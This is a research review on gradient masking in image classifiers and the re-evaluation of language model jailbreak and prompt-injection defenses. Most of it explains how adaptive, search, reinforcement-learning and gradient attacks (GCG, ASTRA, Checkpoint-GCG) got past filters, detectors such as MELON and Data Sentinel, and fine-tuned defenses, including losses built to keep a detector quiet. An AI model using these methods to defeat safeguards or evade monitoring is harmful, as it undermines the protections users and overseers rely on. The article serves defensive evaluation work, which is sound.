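# Do the warning signs of gradient masking apply to language model jailbreak defenses?

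## What is gradient masking, and how was it detected in image classifiers?

Gradient masking occurs when a defense for a neural network leaves an attacker without useful gradients but doesn't eliminate the inputs that defeat the model. Gradients show which small changes to an input will do the most harm, so without them standard attacks fail and the model looks more secure than it is. Researchers working on image classifiers repeatedly encountered this problem between about 2016 and 2020 and drew up warning signs. Developers of large language models now publish defenses against users who coax a model into output it was trained to refuse, and against hostile text in the documents a model reads. Whether the warning signs mean the same thing for these defenses depends on why they worked for image classifiers.

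### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this weakness to small changes adding up across many pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who can change each value by at most $\epsilon$ raises the values with positive weights by $\epsilon$ and lowers those with negative weights by the same amount. The sum then grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. With invented figures of 100,000 pixel values, $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the sum grows by 7, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

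A neural network is more than one weighted sum, but near a given image an attacker can treat it as one. What the attacker needs is the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that measures how far the output of a model with weights $\theta$ is from the correct label $y$ for the image $x$. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by changing $x$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, pixel by pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes this list once and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

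$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that single step with $\epsilon = 0.25$ (pixel values run from 0 to 1) gave one of their networks an error rate of 89.4%.

One step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about the strongest attack that gradients alone allow:

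$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. This limit is a proxy for the requirement that the picture still look the same to a person. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common choice of $\epsilon$ is 8 of 256 brightness levels, or 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.

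Gradient-based attacks work only if the gradient leads to inputs that fool the model. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured, without proof, that no attacker limited to gradients would find a much higher loss. The conjecture doesn't cover attackers who use other methods.

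### How the gradient can disappear while the errors stay

A toy classifier takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1, uses it as a score, and answers "dog" if the score is at least 0.5 and "cat" otherwise. The input 0.42 is a cat, and the attacker may move it by at most 0.1. The loss rises smoothly with the score, so the gradient at 0.42 points upward. The attacker follows it to 0.52, and the classifier answers "dog".

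Now the defender rounds the score down to the nearest tenth. Every input from 0.4 to just under 0.5 gets the score 0.4, and the loss becomes a step function, with a gradient of exactly zero between jumps. PGD therefore takes steps of length zero and stays at 0.42 no matter how many iterations it runs, and the tester records a failed attack. But rounding doesn't change any labels, and 0.52 is still a "dog". An attacker who guesses at random within the bound finds an error one time in ten, and computing the gradient on the unrounded classifier finds one straight away.

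Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, named gradient masking and showed a way around it. The attacker queries the defended model, trains a substitute on its outputs, builds adversarial examples on the substitute, and uses them on the original. In one test, they trained a digit classifier on fast-gradient examples of size 0.15 to harden it, then attacked it with examples of size 0.3. The classifier misclassified 10.12% of the examples computed on the classifier itself and 38.54% of those computed on the substitute, so it was still vulnerable to errors that the direct attack missed. When they trained with perturbations of 0.3 instead, both attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time at that size.

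A model can mask its gradients without having a flat loss surface. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied Inception v3, a classifier for the large ImageNet photo collection, after training on one-step adversarial examples. A model can score well in such training either by becoming robust or by curving the loss surface sharply around each image so that one-step attacks fail. The measurements suggested the second. The model's average gradient was larger than an ordinary Inception v3's (0.17 against 0.10) but pointed in poor directions for an attack.

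In that case the training process had stumbled on masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from how someone designed the defense, whether or not the designer meant it to. They found three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defense contains an operation with no usable derivative (rounding, for example) or is numerically unstable.
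- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomise the network or its input. A gradient computed for one random draw is a bad estimate of the gradient on average.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs many rounds of computation and feeds each result into the next. The gradient through such a chain is a product of many factors, and it shrinks towards zero or blows up.

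### The five warning signs

When an attack fails, a tester needs some way to tell whether the model is robust or is masking its gradients. Athalye and colleagues proposed five observations that should make the tester suspect masking, each of which contradicts an expectation about how attacks should compare. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights, gradients and defense, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's outputs, sometimes with scores.

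1. *One-step attacks beat iterative ones.* With white-box access, an iterative attacker can make the same move as the one-step attacker and then keep going. If the single step still wins, the longer search has probably got stuck at a local peak of the loss.
2. *Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.* Whoever has full access also has the outputs, so the extra information should never hurt. If it does, the gradient was misleading.
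3. *Unbounded attacks fall short of 100% success.* With no limit on distortion, the attacker can swap the cat for a photograph of a dog. A successful input therefore exists for any classifier, and an attack that misses it is searching badly.
4. *Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.* The test is brute force, with 100,000 or more random points inside the bound. Random noise is a weak weapon against an image because its pushes on different pixels mostly cancel (Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that its expected effect along any fixed direction is zero). A guided search ought to come out well ahead.
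5. *A larger bound does not raise success.* The larger region contains the smaller one, so every example that worked before is still available, along with many new ones.

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that these behaviours may not characterise every case of masking. The staircase classifier is an example. It shows the last four signs but not the first, because the attacker is still at 0.42 after either one step or a thousand.

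The premises also differ in strength. Full access includes access to outputs, and a large region contains a smaller one. These premises are true by definition, but they only support comparisons between the best attacks each attacker could mount. Testers run a particular program with a particular step size, and a badly tuned PGD can do worse than a method that uses less compute, even on a model with good gradients. The premise behind random sampling is an empirical claim about spaces with thousands of dimensions, and it fails in the one-dimensional toy, where guessing works one time in ten. Strictly, then, each sign shows that a better attack exists than the one the tester relied on, which either masking or a faulty attack could explain.

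### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues tried their ideas on defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They took the nine whose authors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and kept to the access and distortion bound that each set of authors had stated. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks, which used smooth stand-ins for the non-differentiable parts and averages over the random ones, broke six completely and one in part. For five of the seven, a comparison with the original evaluation is possible:

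| Defense | What hid the gradient | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a discrete code | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the image with non-differentiable and partly random steps | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image at random before classification | 32.8% | 0% |
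| PixelDefend | Cleans the image through a very long computation | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Runs an optimisation loop inside the defense | 70% to over 95%, by model | 55% |

The remaining two were stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random, and a detector based on a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality. The pruning defense fell to 0% accuracy at a bound of 0.031. Its original evaluation had used only single-step gradient attacks. The detector's creators had argued that it was hard to evade but had not proposed it as a defense. Adversarial examples built without considering the detector still fooled it.

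In at least two cases, the original results already contained a warning sign. The thermometer encoding paper reported that the encoding, combined with training on adversarial examples, kept 80% accuracy against a white-box iterative attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another model, which is the second sign. The new attack reduced the combination's accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. For Defense-GAN, an attack with no distortion limit had fooled the most vulnerable model on only 30% of images. The third sign is based on the premise that such an attack should succeed on 100%.

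Defense-GAN is also the one defense that was only partly broken. It replaces each image with a close match from a generative model, then classifies the match. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which would defeat a perfect version of the defense. But the real version's search is imperfect and can return a different image, so their practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

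The count of seven out of nine measures how common masking was in one year's papers. The same team wrote the list of signs and broke the defenses. The study is also a poor guide to how often the signs raise a false alarm, because only two defenses in the sample were unmasked.

### Adversarial training, which passed

The two defenses that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, each round of training first runs PGD against the current model and then trains the model on the results. Formally, it looks for weights that make the worst-case loss small:

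$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With changes limited to 8 brightness levels, a one-step attack reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. Seven-step PGD examples transferred from an independently trained copy of the network reduced it to 64.2%. Accuracy fell further with more steps and with direct rather than indirect access, as the premises of the first two signs predict.

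The Inception v3 network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on one-step attacks showed the reverse ordering. A direct one-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of images, while one transferred from a different, undefended model caused errors on 36.3%. A random jump followed by one gradient step caused errors on 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for two gradient steps, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the local gradient. Both networks were trained on adversarial examples, but the results probably differ because the training used different attacks. A network can easily learn to make one-step attacks fail without becoming robust, but it is much harder to do this against a many-step search from a random start.

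Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of the Mądry defense below what its creators had claimed, and they noted that the original evaluation had included all the tests on their list. The network still got more than half of the attacked images wrong, and Mądry and colleagues themselves called its robustness "still far from satisfactory". But because the results showed no warning signs of gradient masking, the measured accuracy of 46% was probably close to the truth, whereas thermometer encoding's 50% was really zero.

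Image defenses have not changed much since, and none yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and robustness in practice. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in experiments, but it scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and does not protect against kinds of attack it was not trained on. Defenses with provable guarantees typically cover only changes too small for the eye to detect.

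### The 2019 evaluation guide

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned the warning signs into a procedure for anyone who builds or reviews a defense. The tester first states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in a threat model, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works. The main part of the evaluation is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for that particular defense. Carlini and colleagues thought testing with off-the-shelf attacks was of very limited use, because researchers had tuned those attacks on older defenses.

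Several of their checks extend the five signs:

- Plot success against the distortion bound, and extend the plot until attacks reach 100%.
- Double the number of iterations and confirm that success does not rise. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at the usual bound generally settle within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.
- Run at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only the final label, and compare results image by image. There should be very few images on which the gradient attack fails and the gradient-free one succeeds.
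- Build examples on a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible, and check that they succeed less often than direct attacks.
- If the defense is random, fix the randomness and verify that the attack now works. If it still fails, the attack itself is probably broken.

Carlini and colleagues called the items on such a list "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defense could pass every one, while some of the strongest defenses known at the time, including the Mądry network, did not pass them all. Gradient-free attacks can also fail, and in 2019 the most common cause was randomised models. The guide also describes language as much different from images because its inputs are discrete.

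The warning about sufficiency proved accurate within a year. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and broke them all with well-known techniques. By then, nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, deliberately masked gradients by using an activation function with many discontinuities. In several others, the original evaluation used a loss whose maximum did not correspond to a successful attack, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find one. Masking is therefore only one way for an evaluation to overstate robustness. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that each defense needs its own analysis.

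### Terms for attacks on language models

Attackers have different aims with language models, and some of the terms are different too. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that someone plants in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against its user's intent. Researchers usually measure both by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. An ASR means little without the attack budget (the number of steps, queries or samples, or the amount of compute, that the attacker may use) and the judge (the rule, classifier or person that decides whether a reply counts as a success). Image researchers mostly didn't need a judge, because they could compare the classifier's output with a correct label.

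A static attack uses the same set of attack texts against every defense, while in an adaptive attack the attacker redesigns or optimises the attack against the defense under test. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on one model and uses it on another. A gradient-free attack uses no gradients, but even a white-box attacker may choose one. The standard gradient-based attack on language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which swaps tokens, the units of text a model processes, in a string that the attacker adds to the prompt.

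## Which published language model defenses were broken on re-evaluation, and why had they looked strong?

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked twelve published language model defenses and bypassed all of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two of the team, Carlini and Tramèr, had previously broken image defenses. Nasr and colleagues found that researchers usually test language model defenses with a fixed list of old attack texts or an unmodified generic optimiser such as GCG, and judged this worse than the testing in image research a decade earlier.

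A broken defense may have looked strong because it masked its gradients, or because its creators tested it badly in ways unrelated to gradients. The warning signs from the image domain are of little use for detecting such flaws in testing.

### Four families of defense

Prompting defenses add text around the input without changing the model. Spotlighting marks the untrusted data, for example with delimiters, so that the model can ignore any instructions in it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, so that the model keeps following it. Robust prompt optimisation (RPO), which targets jailbreaks, uses gradients to find a protective prompt that blocks a set of known attacks.

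Training defenses change the model's weights. StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune a model (train it further on specialised examples) to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the data it reads. Circuit breakers are a training defense against jailbreaks.

Filtering defenses use a second model to check the first model's inputs or outputs and block whatever it classifies as an attack. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small text classifiers that their developers trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google service.

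Secret-knowledge defenses depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the data under inspection, and flags the data if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON protects agents, which are models that act through software tools such as email. It runs the agent twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with one to summarise the data the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for that action presumably came from the data, and MELON raises an alarm.

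### An attack loop that can do without gradients

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by running them against the defended system, selects the promising ones, and updates the method for proposing more. GCG, which uses gradients to guide its proposals, fits this description, and so does a person writing prompts by hand. Nasr and colleagues count a defense as broken if any version of the loop gets past it.

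Their search attack is an evolutionary algorithm. In each round, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads earlier attempts and their results, then writes eight new variants. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, because a pass or fail result wouldn't show whether failed attempts were getting closer to success. The program keeps a varied pool of good attempts, sorted by properties such as length, so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. The attack could use up to 800 queries per test case.

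The reinforcement learning attack also changes the attacking model, which has no safety training. The model makes five attempts in a row at a test case, receiving the reply and score after each, and repeats this in 32 separate sessions. A training algorithm then adjusts its weights to favour what scored well. The team gave the model the methods section of each defense's paper and wrote a scoring function for each defense. The function for Data Sentinel combined how readily the target model gave the attacker's answer with how readily the detector repeated its secret key, so the attacker had to achieve both at once.

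Both attacks use the defended model's outputs, and in some cases token probabilities or a detector's confidence score, but neither uses the model's gradients.

### Results for the twelve defenses

Eight of the defenses protect agents from prompt injection. The team tested these on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles a user's request while reading data that contains a planted instruction. AgentDojo automatically checks whether the agent carried out that instruction. The team tested RPO and circuit breakers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with its own classifier for scoring replies. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model produced a phrase the attacker had chosen. The team also checked the successful attacks by hand.

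| Defense | Benchmark | Static or original ASR | Adaptive ASR | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | AgentDojo | 28% | 99% | Search |
| Prompt sandwiching | AgentDojo | 21% | 95% | Search |
| RPO | HarmBench | – | 98% / 96% | Reinforcement learning / GCG |
| Circuit breakers | HarmBench | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | Alpaca instructions | near 0% | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
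| MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% | Search |
| Protect AI detector | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% | Search |
| PromptGuard | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% | Search |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% | Search |
| Model Armor | AgentDojo | 28% | 90% | Search |
| Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | near 0% | all trials; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON (on Llama 3.3 70B) | AgentDojo | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design | Search |

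The AgentDojo rows are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except the MELON row and the row for MetaSecAlign, which is a version of Llama 3.3 70B. The static figures in the AgentDojo rows come from the benchmark's standard injection template, except the 2% for MetaSecAlign, which its developers reported. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% on their own cases. The StruQ and Data Sentinel figures are from the original evaluations. The rows can't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks and attacks differ, and Nasr and colleagues picked for each defense the attack they expected to work best.

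Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor had hardly looked strong on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model followed the planted instruction in 30% of static tests with no defense, and these three made almost no difference even against the standard template. Spotlighting's lowest static rate, 1%, came from pairing it with MetaSecAlign, which had a rate of 5% on its own.

Attacks succeeded least often against PIGuard, at 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 49% and 64% on three other models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocks a lot of legitimate data will also stop some attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would resist attacks as well if it were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

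GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the other models. The search succeeded on it in 75% of cases without a defense and 47% with spotlighting. The sampling error on each figure is only about 5 points, so spotlighting probably helped this model at this budget. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have broken it too, but they didn't test this.

Keeping MELON's design secret gave it little protection. Without any information about the defense, the search attack happened to find texts that worked only in the run with the user's real request, and it reached a 76% success rate on Llama 3.3 70B. After the team supplied MELON's design, the search soon began writing planted instructions that applied in only one of the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

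### Static tests

A static test consists of attack texts that once worked on some model, usually an older one. AgentDojo's template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense in place. Anyone who added a defense to that model and ran the standard test would have measured a 0% attack success rate and could easily have credited the defense.

Attack texts can go out of date quickly. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried a well-known template that assigns the model a fictional persona. Within five queries per request, it jailbroke Vicuna, an open model from 2023, on 99 of 100 harmful requests and GPT-4o on none. Sending GPT-4o the same requests undisguised worked for 7 of them. Luo and Han suspect that developers now train their models against such personas. If so, a test set full of these personas mostly measures whether the developer has seen them before.

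Researchers still often compare defenses using fixed attacks. Luo and Han compared 15 defenses using 19 published attacks at equal query budgets, but they did not redesign the attacks for each defense. They conclude that well-chosen combinations of defenses give substantial safety with few drawbacks. That may be true for those 19 attacks, but Nasr and colleagues also got past several detectors used together.

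Test results are more likely to mislead when developers train a defense on the kind of attack they later test it with. MetaSecAlign was trained against templated injections, and it stops them. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) says that the reported success rates for StruQ and its successor SecAlign were based mainly on one injected instruction, which tells the model to print the word "Hacked". The Inception network had the same weakness after training on one-step image attacks.

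The gap between static and adaptive results persisted in June 2026. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged across defenses on the small open model Qwen3-4B, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 11.5 points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had some of the best static scores, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50.0% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had obtained success rates between 71% and 96% against the same three in their main tests. The models differ, but "adaptive" evidently covers attacks of very different strength, and a defense that withstands one may fail against another. The paper also proposes a new defense, so its authors had an interest in the older ones doing badly.

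### Generic attacks

A test can use an optimiser without adapting to the defense. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of optimisation and adaptation in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* by trying adapted and unadapted attack strings on the same defenses. They had white-box access to two agents, built on Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that counts an attack as successful if the agent uses the attacker's chosen tool.

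One of the eight defenses Zhan and colleagues tested was a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. The filter catches much of what GCG produces, because GCG's strings tend to be gibberish. Strings optimised with no defense in mind succeeded against it 24% of the time on Vicuna and 22% on Llama. When Zhan and colleagues switched to a related algorithm that builds more natural text from left to right, the success rates rose to 76% and 61%. Another defense paraphrases incoming data to scramble any optimised string. Against this defense, the unadapted strings succeeded 53% of the time on Vicuna and 8% on Llama, while strings designed to survive the paraphrase succeeded 79% and 54% of the time.

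Detectors needed a change to the loss. The attacker wants the agent to act and the detector to stay quiet, so Zhan and colleagues combined the two aims, with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to set the balance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}.$$

The first term falls as the agent becomes more likely to use the attacker's tool, and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to classify the text as harmless. A fine-tuned detector caught 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

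Attack success ended up above 50% against all eight defenses. The other five were a language model prompted to act as a detector, a warning in the prompt, delimiters around the data, sandwiching, and fine-tuning on failed attacks. Of these, fine-tuning had looked the most convincing on Vicuna, where it reduced the success of ordinary injections from 56% to 12%. Both models were small even in 2025, and Zhan and colleagues tested each defense alone and did not measure its effect on ordinary use. Still, their comparison shows that a competent optimiser can miss a weakness simply because it was not set up to target the defense.

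### Budgets

SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow an injected instruction. The question of budget matters most for this defense because its original evaluation already used a strong optimiser. *SecAlign* (2024) reported that optimised injections succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against two undefended models, and that the defense reduced the success of such attacks by a factor of more than four compared with StruQ. The paper described the result as a hint that it might be possible to secure language models against prompt injection, even though image classifiers had been so difficult to secure.

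Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, attacked SecAlign again with full access to the weights. The original test had allowed the attacker 20 optimised tokens after the injected instruction. Pandya and colleagues added up to 15 more in front of it and ran both GCG and an attack of their own, ASTRA, for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. An attack succeeded if the output began with "Hacked". Each percentage is out of 40 test cases:

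| Tokens before + after the instruction | GCG on Llama 3 8B | ASTRA on Llama 3 8B | GCG on Mistral 7B | ASTRA on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 5 + 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 10 + 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 15 + 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

With 15 extra tokens, unmodified GCG succeeded on 45% of cases on one model and 70% on the other. Some of the gain may come from the position of the extra tokens, which were all placed before the instruction. Even with the original 20 tokens, GCG succeeded noticeably more often than in the first evaluation, where its success rate was near zero. A likely reason is that Pandya and colleagues started from random strings instead of the usual row of exclamation marks. They found that the starting string had a large effect on the outcome of a single run.

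Results for StruQ vary even more. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* cites an originally reported success rate of 4% for GCG on a StruQ-defended Llama 3 8B, while Pandya and colleagues broke 23 of 40 cases with GCG on the same base model. Because GCG's results differ this much between teams, its success rate isn't a reliable measure of a defense's strength.

More compute would not have fixed every evaluation, though. A typical full GCG run already scores 256,000 candidates (500 steps of 512). Nasr and colleagues' successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting needed a median of 14 queries, one more than with no defense. Trying a couple of dozen sensible variations would probably have revealed the weakness.

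The attacker's persistence matters more for some other systems. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations meant to keep secrets, made by an agent that refined its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Among newer models with default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer to leak them.

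### Unsuitable objectives

GCG and ASTRA had the same budget in each row of the table, but they tried to optimise different things. In this setting, GCG searches for tokens that make the exact target output more probable. Pandya and colleagues suspected that this objective guides the search poorly, because the probability can stay tiny across a huge number of strings.

ASTRA begins with a different aim. When a language model produces a token, components called attention heads assign a weight to each earlier token, and these weights determine how much each one contributes to the head's output. If the injected instruction were the only text in the input, the model would follow it. ASTRA therefore looks for tokens that concentrate attention on the injected instruction, by minimising

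$$\mathrm{AttLoss}(x) = \sum_{h} w_h \Big(1 - \sum_{j \in J} A_h[n, j]\Big).$$

Here $J$ is the set of positions that the injected instruction occupies, and $A_h[n,j]$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to position $j$ from the last position, $n$. The weight $w_h$ measures how strongly small changes in that head's attention affect the probability of the target output. Pandya and colleagues set the lowest 75% of these weights to zero, because most heads had little effect and would only have added noise. In the experiment with 30 optimised tokens, for example, this phase lasted 350 steps, and ordinary GCG continued from its result for the last 150.

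The new objective raised the attack's success rate on Mistral from 32.5% to 75% with the original 20 tokens. The gain on Llama was much smaller until the attacker could also add tokens before the instruction. ASTRA broke 10 of the 12 Mistral cases and 8 of the 17 Llama cases that had resisted GCG against StruQ.

An attack that minimises GCG's loss succeeds, because the model is then nearly certain to output the target. Tramèr and colleagues found that some image evaluations used objectives without this property, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed a successful attack. GCG's difficulty is in reaching a low loss, so a tester who checked only that the loss matched the attacker's goal would have approved the objective.

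### Masked gradients

To show that a defense masks its gradients, a tester must show that some inputs defeat it, and that gradient attacks fail to find them but would find such inputs without the defense. Nasr and colleagues showed the first for all twelve defenses. They could not show the second for any, because they used gradients against only one, RPO, and that attack succeeded 96% of the time. They mostly avoided gradients because they consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable in general. Their study is therefore strong evidence that the defenses were poorly evaluated, but it does not show that any of them masks gradients.

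Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that gradient masking did not protect the defenses that both studies tested. They used a gradient-based attack to fool a detector from Protect AI, which appears to be the one that Nasr and colleagues beat with search. Both kinds of attack also beat sandwiching. If masking had protected these defenses, the gradient-based attacks should have failed.

SecAlign is a better candidate for gradient masking. SecAlign reports that GCG quickly drove its loss close to zero on undefended models and on StruQ, but not on models fine-tuned with SecAlign, and treats this difference as a sign of robustness. A tester would see the same difference if the fine-tuning had only made successful attacks harder for GCG to find.

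Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, showed that an attack could still find strings that break SecAlign and StruQ, two defenses that rely on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps, and developers can save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The attack, Checkpoint-GCG, starts with an early checkpoint, which is still easy to fool, and uses the successful string as the starting point for the next checkpoint, repeating this until it reaches the finished model. Neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that a string that works on one is usually close to a string that works on the next. Checkpoint-GCG raised success rates from near zero to as much as 96% on SecAlign and 100% on StruQ.

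Real attackers don't have the checkpoints, but Yang and colleagues found ways to attack without them. An attacker who has the original and the defended weights can approximate the checkpoints by interpolating between the two. Strings optimised on one model also worked on a separately released model with a newer version of SecAlign. The weaknesses were therefore in the defended models themselves, and GCG had missed them because its search started in the wrong place.

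Whether this counts as gradient masking depends on how much the gradient was helping the attack. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then computes the actual loss for 512 of them and keeps the best. Pandya and colleagues compared this with a version that shortlists swaps at random. Both versions ran on 50 test cases in the setting of the SecAlign and StruQ evaluations, with the same starting strings and number of steps. The gradient added almost nothing, since the average difference in the lowest loss reached was close to zero, between −0.2 and 0.7, and varied less as they averaged over more starting strings.

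That is half of the evidence needed to diagnose masking. The other half is the same comparison on an undefended model, which Pandya and colleagues don't report. If gradient-guided shortlists beat random ones on the undefended model but not on SecAlign, then SecAlign's training has masked the gradient. If they do no better on either model, the gradient was never much use for this objective, and SecAlign has made both guided and random search harder. ASTRA's success shows that a better objective exists, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because Pandya and colleagues did not compare guided and random shortlists for that objective.

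The same result weakens the argument from Zhan and colleagues' attacks. GCG may succeed partly or entirely because it makes 512 trials per step, not because the gradient chose them. An image attack such as PGD has no equivalent of these trials, so its success is much stronger evidence that the gradient is useful.

### Designs that the re-evaluation left out

The team behind StruQ and SecAlign gave Pandya and colleagues feedback on their attack. One response to such breaks has been further training. MetaSecAlign, which uses a refined version of SecAlign's method, is the defense whose attack success rate went from 2% to 96%. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks and then rebuilds a different kind of defense, based on the model's internal representations.

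Other defenses do not let the model that reads untrusted text choose the actions. A plan-then-execute design such as CaMeL fixes the sequence of actions from the user's request before it reads any outside data. A planted instruction can still corrupt the content that passes through, but it cannot add an action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues did not test these designs because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their test cases. Their result, that all twelve defenses they tested were broken, therefore applies to defenses that expose the model to the attacker's text when it decides what to do.

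An agent that must plan every step in advance can't carry out a request to do the tasks listed in an email, because it has to read the email to learn what the tasks are. Nasr and colleagues state that designs requiring such planning suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do, though they give no figure. They suggest testing these designs on cases in which the data legitimately influences part of the plan.

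Independent tests of this approach are only beginning. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests one defense that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. Static attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%. These results are preliminary, have not been peer reviewed, come from a sample size of three, and don't cover CaMeL. The paper also cites a benchmark study in which CaMeL and two similar systems blocked legitimate actions in realistic tasks.

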